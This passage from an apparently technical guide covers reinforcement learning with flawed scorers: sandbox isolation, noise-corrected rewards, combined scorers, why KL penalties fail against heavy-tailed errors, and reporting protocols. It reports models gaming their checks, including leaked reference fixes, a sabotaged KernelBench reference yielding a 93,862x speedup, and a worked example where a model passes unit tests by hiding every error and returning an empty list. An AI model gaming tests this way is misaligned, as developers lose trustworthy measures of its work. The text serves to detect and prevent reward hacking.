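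The choice of files copied into the sandbox also matters. In one task, the sandbox received the agent's whole project folder, including test files that replaced the real ones. The loop fixed this by copying only the file the agent was asked to change.

Isolation also has to keep answers away from the model. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run in which SWE-Gym exposed the original fix through a project's version history, and a coding environment called MiMo contained reference solutions on another branch. The developers had audited their environments beforehand but still merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories during the run. A developer should therefore plan to repair environments during training as well.

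### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a scorer's errors are random and their rates are known, a formula can compensate for them on average. With f as the false-positive rate and J as the Youden index,

corrected reward = (score − f) / J

Suppose f and the false-negative rate are both 0.1, so J is 0.8. An accepted reply then gets 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. On average, a correct reply gets 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and a wrong reply gets 0.

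GRPO would cancel this correction when it standardizes the rewards, so *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. The paper also tests Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.25 in this example. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty but doesn't change which replies training favors, so it can't stop a model from exploiting a false positive.

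In their tests on GSM8K, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2% with AceMath-7B-RM as the scorer. Qwen3-0.6B gained 2.3 points, and gains on code were at most 1.5 points. In one experiment with artificial errors, the corrected run reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for training with perfect scores. Removing the effect of errors can't explain why the corrected run did better than training without errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization, but the stronger updates may also have helped.

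The method needs labeled answers to estimate the rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside about 1,500 GSM8K problems and changed numbers in half of the answers to make them wrong. A scorer may catch these artificial mistakes more easily than the model's own, which would make the estimate of f too low. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed when wrong reference answers matched the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

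### Combining scorers

Suppose two scorers each accept 90% of correct replies and 10% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to accept a reply lowers these shares to 81% and 1%. Requiring only one raises them to 99% and 19%. J, the difference between the two shares, is 0.8 either way, so the choice depends on which error is worse. Requiring both is safer when the model might exploit false positives, while requiring only one recovers correct answers that the stricter rule would reject.

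The experiments with Math-Verify took the second approach by having a small language model recheck only the answers that a rule rejected. Gupta and Joshi describe another such method, TinyV, in which the second check made each training step only 6% slower, but the check's own false-positive rate is unreported. A judge that scores every reply uses more resources because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, it needs extra memory and computation throughout training.

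Real scorers often make the same mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average verdict of four language models as the reward. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average verdict kept rising. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine frontier judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones. Combining different methods, such as unit tests and a judge that reads the code, makes shared errors less likely than adding more judges does.

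Occasionally using a trusted scorer helps only partly. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Egashira and colleagues used a perfect scorer every ten steps, models that would otherwise have stalled kept learning, but more slowly. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty may not stop a policy from exploiting the scorer's errors if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are relatively common.

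Suppose a model occasionally writes a reply with an enormous, undeserved score, and this raises its average reward by at least 10. One reply in 100 is enough if the score is 1,000, or one in 100,000 if the score is a million. The table shows the KL divergence for two scorers. The reference model's chance of a score of at least t is 1/t² with the heavy-tailed scorer and e^(−t) with the light-tailed one.

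| Score of the extreme reply | How often the model writes one | KL, heavy-tailed | KL, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy-tailed scorer, larger errors let the model gain the same reward with less divergence from the original model, because it needs them less often. The reward can grow without bound while the divergence shrinks to zero. Nearly all the replies are then the same as before training, so their true quality hardly improves. The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

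The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. A score with a fixed maximum, such as 0 or 1, also rules out this failure. Ratios without a maximum are riskier. KernelBench rewards the speed of the model's code relative to a reference program. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, one attacker sabotaged the reference to get a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Capping the speedup that counts would limit the reward for such an exploit but wouldn't prevent it.

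Even with a KL penalty, a model trained on a bounded score can learn a trick that always earns a 1. The penalty can also hold back useful changes. In one of the multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues, where the scorer accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, a stronger penalty reduced true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The stronger penalty kept the model close to its original mix of right and wrong accepted answers.

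### Stopping in time and reading the results

A held-out scorer can show when further training has stopped helping. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, the training reward was still rising after step 250, but the isomorphic score had leveled off. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) made the same comparison for every rollout of a 4-billion-parameter model, using tasks with an exact scorer. Training on one flawed scorer produced a lower true reward than training on the exact scorer in every repeated run, although the difference was not statistically significant in all of them.

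When a held-out scorer is used to decide when to stop, the score it gives the best checkpoint tends to be too high. With 20 equally good checkpoints, 500 test problems and a true accuracy of 60%, independent random errors would raise the best score by about 4 points. The final result should therefore come from problems, and preferably a scorer, that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

After training, people should read a random sample of accepted replies, as well as replies on which the training scorer and the held-out scorer disagree. The random sample gives an estimate of the error rate. If a sample of 100 contains no wrong replies, the true share of wrong ones could still be as high as about 3%. The disagreements help explain the errors, but they don't show which scorer is right. Rajan checked passing patches from a public leaderboard and found 542 that behaved differently from the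 reference on a stated requirement, but a strict review by language models confirmed only 12 of them as wrong.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol for reporting these results. It covers the scorer, its errors, the training run, the evaluation and the data, with an extra item for training without reference answers. They ask for the scorer's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

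Suppose a developer trains a model on Python tasks with five unit tests each, and reviewers label 400 of the model's programs before training and another 400 afterward.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 152 of 160 | 252 of 260 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 24 of 240 | 49 of 140 |
| False-negative rate | 5% | 3% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 35% |
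| J, with 95% interval | 0.85 (0.80–0.90) | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) |
| Score from the unit tests | 44% | 75% |
| True accuracy | 40% | 65% |

The rest of the report could look like this:

| What the protocol asks for | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Scorer and settings | Five tests per task, 10-second limit, fresh sandbox; 40 other tests per task for evaluation |
| Pattern of errors | 31 of the 49 final false positives hide every error and return an empty list; none did before training |
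| Scoring failures | 0.4% of programs got no verdict |
| Checkpoints and repeated runs | True accuracy of 67% at the best checkpoint and 65% at the end; two other runs ended at 62% and 66% |
| Baselines | 46% after training with a reward for format alone; 41% with random rewards |
| Other models and new tasks | A model from another family gained 18 points; on tasks newer than either model, the gains were 17 and 14 points |
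| Reference data | Reviewers found wrong tests in 4 of 100 sampled tasks |

The unit-test score rose by 31 points and true accuracy by 25, so about a fifth of the apparent gain was false. Training on format alone produced a gain of 6 points, which leaves about 19 that may have come from learning to program better.

The false-positive rate may have risen only because training removed the bugs that the tests catch, leaving the ones they miss. The pattern of errors is stronger evidence that the model exploited the tests, because the empty-list trick appeared only during training and works on many tasks. That also makes it the first error to repair. If new tests rejected those 31 programs and no correct ones, the false-positive rate on this sample would fall to 13% and J would return to 0.84. The developer would then need to train again from the original model and label a new sample, since the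 model could learn a different trick in the next run.
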